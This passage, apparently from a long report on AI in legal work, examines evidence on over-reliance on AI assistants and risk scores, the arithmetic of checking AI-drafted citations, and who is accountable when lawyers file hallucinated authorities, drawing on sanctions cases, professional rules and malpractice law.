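Across the seven requirements, students alone were right on average about 88 percent of the time, the model alone 93 percent, and students with the model 94 percent. The small difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model helped the students, but only weak evidence that students with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

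The accuracy figures also combine missed defects with wrongly rejected claims, which matter to different people. On the payment date, the published rates imply that unaided students missed about three defects and wrongly rejected about 42 sound claims, while students with the assistant missed one defect and wrongly rejected about 23 sound claims. Nearly all of that gain went to plaintiffs with valid claims. On the check that the request matched the complaint, the assistant instead helped students catch excessive requests. Students with it caught 17 of 18, compared with 11 for those without it. The unaided students were much more suspicious than the court, which approves nearly every request, so the assistant might have quite a different effect on court staff.

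The model's accuracy implies that it gave roughly 100 wrong recommendations out of 1,428. Students caught most of these, but those who saw the wrong recommendations tended to do slightly worse on these cases than students who had not. This over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement, and students gained more from accepting correct recommendations than they lost from accepting wrong ones.

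This result is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy to check because each question had a fairly definite answer somewhere in the file and the assistant showed the reviewer where to look. The trial was also a single four-hour session. Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to trust the assistant too much or too little over weeks and months, and they plan a year-long study with the court.

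Court staff average four minutes a case, while the students could take ten. Judging by the time saved, students with the assistant spent a little over four minutes per case on the seven requirements, and students without it a little under six. Experienced staff who still spent four minutes on each case could probably check the assistant as carefully as the students did. But if the court used the saved time to clear more cases, staff might stop opening the cited pages.

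### Judges and risk scores

Most research on how real judges respond to machine advice concerns risk scores like the one in *Loomis*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found no sign that judges rely too much on the scores.

Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but their error rates about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

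Judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway, so the 70 percent doesn't measure reliance. The judges also weren't necessarily wrong to depart from the score in the other 30 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the tool alone would have led to more errors than leaving the decision to the judges, because the tool recommended cash bail too often.

Stevenson and Doleac studied a risk tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Their simulation suggests that if judges had followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. Judges often departed from it. They were more lenient than the tool recommended towards some defendants, depending on age, marital status and employment, and harsher towards Black defendants. The tool's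 influence also fell over time. This is evidence against the common fear that judges gradually stop thinking once a score is available, although these judges may have been ignoring good advice.

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. A court that wants judges to rely on the algorithm appropriately therefore can't just encourage more or fewer overrides.

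The evidence on over-reliance is weaker than the review's conclusion suggests. Similar error rates with and without a score could mean that judges ignored the score, or that they followed it both where it helped and where it hurt. Wrong recommendations are also hard to identify, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, whereas reviewers in the debt cases could look up the answer.

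Other research in the same review suggests that judges are not generally resistant to outside suggestions. In experiments by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, irrelevant numbers influenced legal experts' sentencing decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found signs of the same effect in real sentences by studying cases in which someone had made a calculation error under the sentencing guidelines. In a 1975 study, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but in fact they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges may be unimpressed by risk scores in particular but still defer to other kinds of advice.

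### From a score to a draft

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately left document generation out of their review, and there are good reasons not to extend its findings to drafts. Ignoring a risk score makes no extra work for a judge, since she has to write her decision either way, but if she rejects a finished draft, she has to write her own. Unlike a score, a draft also contains an argument, with the evidence ordered to support its conclusion. To reject that conclusion, she must notice what is wrong with the reasoning or remember something the draft left out.

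Gultekin-Várkonyi worries that fluent drafts encourage people to defer to them, and gives the example of Julien Neals, a US district judge who withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. The example shows that a faulty opinion can get through a judge's office and be published, but we can't estimate from one case how often that happens.

Research outside law gives some support to the worry. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that search software for security flaws, explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, but make them less likely to do so when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The debt assistant meets that condition, since reading a highlighted line takes less time than searching 55 pages for it. A draft argument often doesn't, because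 a lawyer may have to read a whole line of cases to check that a brief has characterised them fairly, which is most of the work she hoped to avoid.

No published experiment seems to have tested over-reliance directly by giving practising lawyers or judges a persuasive draft with known errors, counting how many they catch, and comparing them with an unaided group. In the student trials of drafting and revision, researchers graded the finished work but did not count how many of the model's errors the students caught.

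The materials for such an experiment already exist. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from real appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and used them to test software. Researchers could give the same excerpts to lawyers, perhaps allowing some ten minutes and others an hour. Until someone runs such a test, any figure for how many errors a lawyer catches in a draft is an assumption.

### The arithmetic of checking

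Suppose a model drafts a brief with 40 citations, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. On average, the brief contains two errors. A lawyer checks every citation and catches 80 percent of the errors, so the chance that any one citation is wrong and goes uncaught is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 percent.

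| What the lawyer checks | Chance that at least one error survives | Time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | None |
| Half the citations, catching 80% of their errors | 71% | 2 hours |
| All the citations, catching 80% of the errors | 33% | 4 hours |

If a lawyer checks half the citations, the unchecked half will still contain an error about 64 percent of the time. Even checking every citation leaves a one in three chance of filing something false. To get that chance below 5 percent, the lawyer would have to catch more than 97 percent of the errors.

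The 5 percent is only an illustration, though a reasonable one given the 6.6 percent that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1. A good research tool in late 2026 may do much better. But if 1 percent of citations were wrong, an unchecked brief would still have a 33 percent chance of containing an error, the same as the carefully checked brief in the table.

Real errors probably aren't independent. If a model gets a statute wrong, every paragraph that relies on that statute may be wrong too. At the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more briefs without errors but puts more errors in the faulty ones. A lawyer who finds one bad citation should therefore trust the rest less, especially those on the same point.

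The full check takes four hours, which the lawyer has to subtract from the drafting time saved. If the model cuts the work by a quarter, roughly the middle of the range in the student trials, the brief would have to take 16 hours without AI for the saving to cover the check. This calculation somewhat understates the model's benefit, because the students' times already included whatever checking they did.

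Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that, in general, the faster AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Slaw's reply, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the argument rests on no new empirical evidence and that lawyers use these tools for particular parts of a file, not for everything. In the debt trial, students checked the assistant's work and still finished faster, which supports the objection. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, as with a legal argument built on unfamiliar cases.

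Better models could make careful checking harder to justify to a busy lawyer. In the example, four hours of checking catches 1.6 errors on average, or one every two and a half hours. If only 1 percent of citations were wrong, she would spend twelve and a half hours for each error caught. Each error would be just as damaging if it reached the court, but she would find none in many of her briefs, and it would be natural to start skimming.

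A sensible lawyer would check the most important propositions most carefully. Suppose her argument depends on eight of the 40. If she checks none of them, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of the eight is wrong. If she spends 15 minutes on each, two hours in total, and catches 95 percent of the errors, that chance falls to 2 percent. She can't ignore the other 32, because her professional duty to verify covers the whole filing, but she could check them more quickly.

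### Can software do the checking?

Liu and colleagues used their excerpts with planted errors to test whether AI could check citations. An agent built on GPT-5, which could search legal databases and read the cases, caught 84.4 percent of the errors, but about 60 percent of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, caught only 63 percent of the errors, but just 24 percent of its warnings were false alarms. At those catch rates, the 40-citation brief would have a 27 percent chance of still containing an error after the GPT-5 agent checked it, and a 53 percent chance after Claude Code did.

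False alarms matter because people tend to stop using a system that raises too many of them. They would also be more common in practice, where fewer citations would be wrong than in the test, in which roughly a quarter were. Some of the test's false alarms resulted from gaps in the free database that the agents searched. Of the 132 correct citations that the database didn't return, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged about two thirds as errors, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter.

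The GPT-5 agent found 95 percent of altered quotations and 83 percent of misstated holdings, but only 53 percent of wrong page numbers. Free copies of judgments often lack the official page numbers, so a lawyer with a commercial subscription could catch more of those errors. The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that people had made in the original briefs, all filed before 2022. A fair test of AI drafting would therefore compare the error rate in checked AI drafts with the rate in ordinary briefs.

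For now, software seems most useful for finding the citations to check first. Important citations still need checking when the software flags nothing, since even the better checker missed about one error in six.

### Which practices help?

Forming a view before seeing the model's answer has the best experimental support, though the experiments were done outside law. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. It makes particular sense for forecasts, because the research on irrelevant numbers suggests that seeing the model's figure first would influence a lawyer's own estimate. The case is less clear for research and drafting, because reaching a view may require most of the work, and the Minnesota students who began with a model later wrote better memos without it. As a compromise, lawyers could note the main issues and the likely answer before opening the model's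 draft, but nobody has tested this on them.

Citations to exact passages are the most promising feature of the debt assistant. The gains were largest and clearest on requirements that made students search many pages for a specific fact. Gains were smaller on tracing the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, and students with and without the assistant both caught only three of six defects there. But Worledge and colleagues did not test a version without citations, so their trial can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. A link to an exact passage helps only if someone opens it and reads the surrounding text, because a judge may state a rule in one paragraph and reject it in the next.

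A lawyer has to check both that a cited case exists and that it supports the proposition it is cited for. This means reading the relevant passage to see whether the court decided the question or only mentioned it. It helps to read the passage before rereading the draft's description, so that the draft's wording doesn't shape how she understands it. Asking the same model whether the citation is accurate is no substitute, because the model may repeat its original misreading.

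None of this, including the 40-citation check, will reveal an authority that the draft left out. An experienced lawyer may notice that a familiar case is absent, and she can search for contrary authority without repeating all the research, so Williams slightly overstates the problem in arguing that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. She could look up later decisions that criticise the cases in the draft, search for the rule her opponent would want, and check the rulings of the appeal court that binds her judge. A New York judge has identified the failure to cite such rulings as a major problem in AI-generated filings. There is no trial evidence on how many omissions such a search would catch.

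When thorough checking takes too much effort, the options Williams suggests include turning down the task, not using the tool, and using it only for the parts one can verify. The last is often the most practical. A lawyer could have a model build a chronology with page references but write the legal argument herself. Mehmood and colleagues found that judges in Pakistan moved towards a similar choice after training.

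Instructing people to verify is less reliable. Williams describes a Mississippi case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification. Experience may do more than a policy to make people check. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. However, the students were describing their own habits, and the cause could run the other way, since people who check more will find more fabrications.

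A firm could learn more by planting errors in drafts and telling its lawyers that it sometimes does so. This would give them a reason to stay alert even when the model is usually right, and it would replace the assumed 80 percent catch rate with a measured one. Before a draft went out, the firm would have to remove any planted errors its lawyers had missed. One firm's results would be imprecise. If its lawyers caught 15 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 90 percent. Williams makes a similar complaint about firms' private pilots, which are small, differently designed and rarely shared. Firms and courts would need to pool their results, by type of error and type of task, before a lawyer could use them to decide how long to spend checking a brief.

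## Who is accountable when a lawyer relies on wrong advice?

A lawyer can check a brief carefully and still file a false citation. Several people have usually worked on the brief before it is filed, and different rules determine who among them is accountable for the error.

Suppose the haulage company with the faulty trailers stops paying, and the finance company sues it for $120,000 in a federal court in Virginia. A junior lawyer at the haulage company's New York law firm drafts a brief with a legal research tool, which cites a real case for a rule that the case doesn't contain. A senior lawyer likes the argument and signs the brief. The partner in charge never sees it. A Virginia lawyer, hired because the court requires a local colleague, also signs the brief and files it. The other side looks up the case, the judge strikes the brief, and the haulage company loses.

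### What a signature certifies

The main rule in US federal courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a brief certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law, or by a reasonable argument for changing it, as far as she can tell after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". This doesn't guarantee that she is right, so if she reads a case and misjudges how broadly it applies, she has probably complied. But an honest belief in a case she never opened isn't enough.

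*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first well-known case in which a court applied the rule to AI errors. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases. Both stood by decisions ChatGPT had invented, even after their opponents couldn't find them. The judge made the two lawyers and their firm pay $5,000.

In the trailer lawsuit, the rule attributed to a real case doesn't exist. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) dealt with similar errors under Delaware's version of Rule 11 in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. Richard Rollo, who represented the plaintiffs, had used a generative AI tool to revise a brief and filed it without checking the citations. When his opponents pointed out invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. It still cited one decision for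 a general statement about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, although that decision concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. Rollo attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. The judge replied that a lawyer can't meet the duties of candour and reasonable inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

Rule 11 covers only papers presented to a court, so it wouldn't cover the letter that advised a client to give up its appeal. A penalty may be no harsher than deterrence requires. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper, but she gets no such grace period when the judge acts on their own initiative. Some appeal courts expect something close to bad faith before a judge fines a lawyer in that way, which is partly why the lawyers' behaviour after the challenge mattered so much in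 *Mata*.

A lawyer who admits AI errors early can still face sanctions. In a Delaware patent case in 2026, a lawyer told Judge Choe-Groves that his use of generative AI had caused multiple errors in a joint brief. She still ordered him to explain why she shouldn't sanction him.

Rule 11 also doesn't depend on who chose the arguments. If a lawyer lets a model choose all of them, the model's output may be decisive, in the sense used earlier, for the whole strategy. The lawyer can still satisfy the rule by reading the cases and confirming that they support what the brief says.

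### The drafter, the supervisor and local counsel

The junior lawyer didn't sign or file the brief, so Rule 11 probably doesn't apply to him, but professional conduct rules do. Most US states base these rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which make a junior lawyer responsible for his own conduct even when he follows instructions. He has a defence if he accepted a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable question. That defence may apply when it is debatable whether a judgment contains a particular rule, but not when nobody has read the judgment.

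The American Bar Association applied its rules to lawyers' use of language models in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it later summarises. The standard is stricter for court filings, where the lawyer must review both the analysis and the citations and correct misstatements and misleading arguments. The lawyer must also add any controlling authority the draft omits, so looking up only the cases it cites isn't enough.

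Under the same opinion, lawyers may not rely on a model alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. This rule is nearly a ban on decisive use, and the lawyer with forty files probably broke it. But the opinion is guidance for the state authorities that discipline lawyers, and they would rarely have reason to investigate a well-written letter from a lawyer who seems competent.

The partner who never saw the brief isn't automatically responsible for it. A supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that her juniors follow the rules. She is responsible for a junior's violation if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. Opinion 512 adds that managers should set clear policies on AI and that supervisors should see that lawyers are trained. A partner who gave the junior a new research tool without instructions risks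 discipline for her own failure to supervise, but she may not if he ignored sensible instructions.

The Virginia lawyer's signature carries the same certification as anyone else's, even if he only filed what he received from New York. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, a visiting lawyer and a local lawyer both signed a filing that cited an invented case. The visiting lawyer admitted using AI to research it, and the local lawyer admitted filing it without checking. In a case against IBSpot.com, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania pointed out that the local lawyer had sworn to remain responsible for his New York colleague's filings. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock.com* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas made every lawyer named on the plaintiff's signature blocks explain why it shouldn't sanction them.

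Courts take a lawyer's role into account when they choose the penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but none on local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

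This seems humane, and a fine would probably have taught him little. But if late delivery excuses local counsel from paying a fine, visiting lawyers have less reason to send drafts early, and the local signature offers less protection in rushed filings, where the court most needs it. The finding of misconduct limits that risk, since lawyers generally care about their records.

### When the firm answers too

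The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that Rule 11 applied only to the individual lawyer who signed the filing. A 1993 amendment reversed this, so a court must now hold the firm jointly responsible for a violation by its partners, associates or employees unless there are "exceptional circumstances". Delaware's rule has the same wording.

Vice Chancellor Will therefore ordered Rollo's firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to answer alongside him. She asked what written policies it had, how it had communicated them to the people involved, and what safeguards it planned. Her decision in November spared the firm but made Rollo pay $2,500 himself. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* recounts that the firm had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output since July 2025, and that more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The court treated these safeguards as exceptional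 circumstances.

Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, a search tool the firm hadn't yet approved for wider use. He had used it to help draft and shorten some of his arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed without rechecking their work. The court saw no point in ordering him to take a course on AI ethics, because he had already taken several and led training himself.

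It makes sense to spare a firm that has done what regulators recommend, because a firm that pays regardless has less to gain from writing a policy and training people. But a policy and a training course are hardly exceptional at a large law firm in 2026, and if they are enough, the exception could apply in many of the cases the rule was meant to cover. The firm's safeguards are also hard to separate from Rollo, who was a director and helped run them. A better test might be whether the firm checked that people followed the policy, for example by sampling filings before they went out.

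Other courts have made firms pay. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports that a New York lawyer and his firm were sanctioned $10,500 for a brief with fabricated citations and inaccurate quotations.

### English courts after *Ayinde*

England has no exact equivalent of Rule 11, and its courts rely instead on the lawyer's duty to the court, which professional regulators also enforce. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist.

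The High Court treated research done with AI much like a trainee's work or internet search results, which a lawyer has to check against authoritative sources before using. If a lawyer fails to do so, the court can criticise them publicly, make a costs order, refer them to a regulator, start contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, refer them to the police. The court considered the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about who had supervised her. It referred her to her regulator.

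The judges also said that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers comply, and that courts in later cases will ask whether they did. Their accountability is less automatic than joint liability under Rule 11. A costs order against a lawyer requires conduct that was improper, unreasonable or negligent and that caused someone unnecessary expense. Contempt generally requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or didn't care whether it was. An ordinary failure to check will more often lead to a referral to a regulator.

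### From a small fine to losing the right to practise

Fines for a first AI error are often small. Rollo's $2,500 fine is probably worth a few hours of a senior lawyer's time. Heavier penalties usually involve more than the original mistake.

The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes what led to the suspension. Wilson had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. When a federal court ordered her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases, some with slightly different names, and did not admit to using AI until the judge asked. She had also misrepresented seven real cases. The federal court fined her $7,500, and she had paid none of it by her disciplinary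 hearing.

The suspension covered neglect and dishonesty in other clients' matters as well as the four false citations. Even if Wilson had withdrawn the citations at once, she might still have faced discipline over the other clients.

Brinsa describes a similar progression at the US Justice Department. A government lawyer told a court that fabricated quotations came from a draft he had filed by mistake, but didn't mention that an AI platform had produced them. The department's internal investigators found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour and referred him for possible discipline.

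Even without such a false story, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants before it for two years, according to *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026). Her submission cited invented cases and relied on real ones that contradicted her position. She admitted using AI and not checking enough, but called the problems "inaccuracies" and "citation errors". The court found a pattern of substantive errors, many of which a quick search of its own database would have revealed. It had also spent considerable time checking the submission and writing to the others involved.

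Inexperience is a weak excuse, especially when the lawyer has practised for decades or held a licence that long. Reason (2026) quotes a ruling on a man who had been a lawyer for nearly 40 years but said he didn't normally practise law and relied on local counsel for court filings. The court said any first-semester law student would know to check whether an authority supports the point. The lawyer had asked for a penalty of $950 because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions.

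### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, runs the public tracker that had recorded 933 misstatements of real authorities by October. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

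Charlotin may be right, but his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't establish how often lawyers file false citations. He explains that it covers court decisions about hallucinated content, and that the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger. A false citation enters the count only if someone notices it, a judge mentions it in a ruling, and Charlotin finds that ruling. His coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The database also includes people who represent themselves, so its total isn't a count of careless lawyers.

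Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people filed in the third quarter, or what share of the faulty ones courts noticed and wrote about. If people filed a million, 376 cases would be about one in 2,660. If courts also noticed and wrote about only one in twenty faulty documents, the true rate would be about one in 133.

The decline is also hard to interpret. Better models should invent fewer cases, but judges may have stopped writing about errors that no longer surprise them, and recent totals may rise as more rulings are found. The count could also fall if errors shifted from invented cases to misstated holdings of real ones, even if briefs were no more accurate. The database is much better evidence of what courts do once they find an error, because it collects their rulings.

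### Why the software supplier rarely pays

Courts don't accept a research tool's error as an excuse, so blaming the tool that invented the rule wouldn't protect the haulage company's lawyers. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania made a lawyer pay $4,000 for eight fake citations, which came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2025), the fabricated citations came from Descrybe.AI, a tool built for legal research, but the sanctions order was still about the lawyer's conduct.

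These rulings settle what the lawyer owes the court. Whether the supplier owes the lawyer anything usually depends on their contract, which tends to favour the supplier. OpenAI's terms for individual users, in the version that took effect in December 2024, warn that output may be wrong and is no substitute for professional advice. The terms require users to evaluate the output's accuracy, with human review where appropriate. They also limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. For someone who paid $20 a month throughout that period, the limit is $240, while the claim in the trailer case was for $120,000. Large firms negotiate their own contracts and may get better terms.

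A supplier has a fair argument for such a clause. It doesn't know the client's facts or what the lawyer will do with an answer, and one subscription might produce thousands of answers on claims worth millions. The lawyer can also open the cited case, so she is better placed to catch a particular error.

The supplier is better placed than a law firm to know how often its system makes errors, because it can test the system on thousands of questions, while a firm sees a small and unrepresentative sample. A supplier could therefore promise a maximum rate of invented citations on a published test and pay compensation if the system exceeded it. Lawyers would still have to check each citation, but they wouldn't bear all the losses from an unusually unreliable product.

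A disclaimer doesn't always protect the supplier. Courts may refuse to enforce it, particularly against claims of fraud, and a supplier that advertises accuracy it hasn't tested can face action for misleading customers. The US Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay, which had sold consumers a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 over advertising of that kind.

The haulage company never agreed to the supplier's terms, so it could try to sue the supplier directly, but courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss between parties with no contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. However, its strict liability is for harm such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and doesn't extend to losing a lawsuit.

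### What the client can recover

Even when a court punishes the lawyer, the client may be the one who loses the case. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that in *Couvrette*, a federal court struck the plaintiffs' briefs, permanently dismissed their claims and imposed a $15,500 sanction. The briefs had other faults, including a false word count, and the court found that local counsel had also committed a wilful violation. Maatman, Noelle and Underwood (2026), in *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*, describe a California judge who fined a lawyer only $250 but struck a motion to approve a settlement of workers' wage claims, which delayed the settlement for the workers.

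Courts can also protect clients. Under Rule 11, a judge can't fine a represented client for a brief's bad legal arguments, and the federal court in Wilson's case declined to hold her client in contempt. Rollo's clients won their dispute despite his brief. But other rules may allow a court to penalise the client. UIC Law Library reports that the court in *Couvrette* sanctioned the plaintiffs as well as their visiting lawyer.

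Sanctions seldom compensate the client. Rollo's $2,500 sanction went to the court. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, after sanctions had already ended the case. A client who wants to recover her own loss usually has to sue her lawyer for negligence, called malpractice in the US.

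She must prove that the lawyer worked below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer and that this caused her loss. Leaving a cited case unread should normally satisfy the first requirement. Causation is harder. In most US states, the haulage company would have to show that it would probably have won with a sound brief, so a court would have to try the trailer dispute inside the malpractice case. English courts usually value the lost chance instead:

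| Chance of winning with a sound brief | Typical US award on a $120,000 loss | Typical English award |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Nothing | $36,000 |
| 60% | $120,000 | $72,000 |

The same requirement may leave the company that missed its appeal deadline without compensation. Negligence law compensates clients for harm caused by careless work. If a careful lawyer would also have put the company's chances at 30 percent and advised it to accept the loss, the lawyer's careless method did not harm the company. The company also may never learn how its lawyer produced the letter.

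Courts have published many more sanctions orders over AI errors than judgments awarding clients damages for them. Wilson owes a couple $625,000 for malpractice, but that judgment concerned a roofing dispute. Delay may explain part of the gap, because a client often has to lose the original case before she can sue. Insurers also settle many claims privately, so clients may be losing money despite the lack of judgments.

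Insurance determines whether a client who wins a claim against a lawyer gets paid. Lawyers' policies normally cover negligent work, whether or not the lawyer used AI, but often exclude fines and deliberate dishonesty. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of liability cover, and a similar clause in a law firm's policy could leave a client with a judgment against a lawyer who can't pay it. Clients of English solicitors are better protected because the solicitors' regulator requires at least £2 million or £3 million of cover per claim, depending on the type of firm, and restricts which exclusions insurers may include.

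### The lawyer as a fuse

All these rules make a person responsible for the error, but that person may have had little control over the process that produced it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human nearest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly in conditions that automation had left them poorly prepared for.

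Akber Datoo makes a similar argument in the *Law Society Gazette*. He co-chairs the Technology and Law Committee of the Law Society, the professional body for English solicitors. He compares the lawyer to a fuse, which has no control over the current and burns out when the load is too high. Several people and systems now share the work on a case, but courts still look to the one person named on the document. He writes that a lawyer who doesn't understand the system, or lacks the time and authority to challenge it, isn't really exercising professional judgment.

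He draws on *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, an English case about delegation to people. English law allows only authorised lawyers to conduct litigation. An employee without that authorisation had done much of the work on a case, and the High Court ruled that supervision by a solicitor didn't make this lawful. The Court of Appeal was less strict, ruling that an unauthorised person may carry out the tasks for an authorised lawyer if the lawyer keeps responsibility and properly directs, manages, supervises and controls the work. It left the details to regulators, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority is reviewing its guidance.

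*Mazur* wasn't about AI, and Datoo acknowledges that the legislation doesn't define when software stops being a lawyer's tool and starts to conduct the case. But a system might draft the pleading, choose the next procedural step and file the document while a solicitor glances at each stage. If the Court of Appeal's standard applied by analogy, the solicitor's formal responsibility wouldn't be enough, because she would also have to control the work. The law would then depend much more on whether she really decided anything.

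One reply to Datoo is that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected, can decline to use or sign what she can't check. For citations this is mostly convincing. The senior lawyer in the trailer case could have opened the cited judgment and found in a few minutes that the rule wasn't there. Rollo is an even poorer example of a moral crumple zone, since he chose the tool, led the pilot project and had authority over the brief. The paralegal, if anyone, was in danger of taking the blame for someone else's decision, and she was protected by the rule that a lawyer can't delegate the duty.

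The reply is weaker for people with less power. The junior lawyer may have had one night to finish the brief, and refusing could have harmed his career. The Virginia lawyer could have asked the court for more time or refused to file, at the risk of losing a source of work. Their professional duties rightly remain under pressure, because the client and the court can't protect themselves from it. But whoever set the deadline shares the blame.

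Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that a British legal taskforce warned in July 2026 that lawyers who decline to use AI could also face negligence claims. The standard of competent work depends partly on what other lawyers do, so a lawyer who misses a document that a common tool would have found may eventually have to explain why she didn't use it. She still wouldn't have to sign anything unchecked, since she could use the tool to find the document and then read it herself.

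But a lawyer needs hours to read what the tool found, and her firm largely decides how many she has. A lawyer with forty files can refuse one unverified draft, but she can't refuse them all and keep her job. When a workload makes checking impossible, the firm should share responsibility, even if it has a good written policy. In the order, Will asked Rollo who had entered the prompts and how the citation check had worked, and asked Rollo's firm about its rules and training. Courts could also ask how many hours the firm had allowed for the check.

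## How much can a judge or arbitrator leave to a model?

Suppose the two companies in the trailer dispute had gone to arbitration and chosen a retired judge who knows equipment leasing well. If the arbitrator let a model pick the winner, the loser could complain even if the model was right, because the companies agreed to be bound by the arbitrator's own decision. The haulage company would have little to complain about if its lawyer let a model write her arguments and they turned out to be good.

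People who go to court don't choose their judge, but they are entitled to a decision by the person appointed to hear them, usually with that person's reasons. The loser can learn from the reasons why she lost, and a higher court can review them. A lawyer's argument, by contrast, can succeed on its merits no matter who thought of it, and the judge is free to reject it.

Clerks do research for judges and arbitrators and often write drafts for them. Courts had to decide how much of this help was acceptable long before language models existed.

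### The arbitrator whose assistant wrote the first draft

South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal gave one of the clearest rulings on help from human assistants in *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd v Diversified Health Systems* (2002). The sellers of a business that managed medicine benefits claimed that the buyer still owed them R20 million of the price and about R4 million in interest. The arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, an attorney with about forty years' experience, rejected their claims and the buyer's counterclaim. The sellers then received an itemised bill and concluded from it that his assistant, Dario Milo, had written the award.

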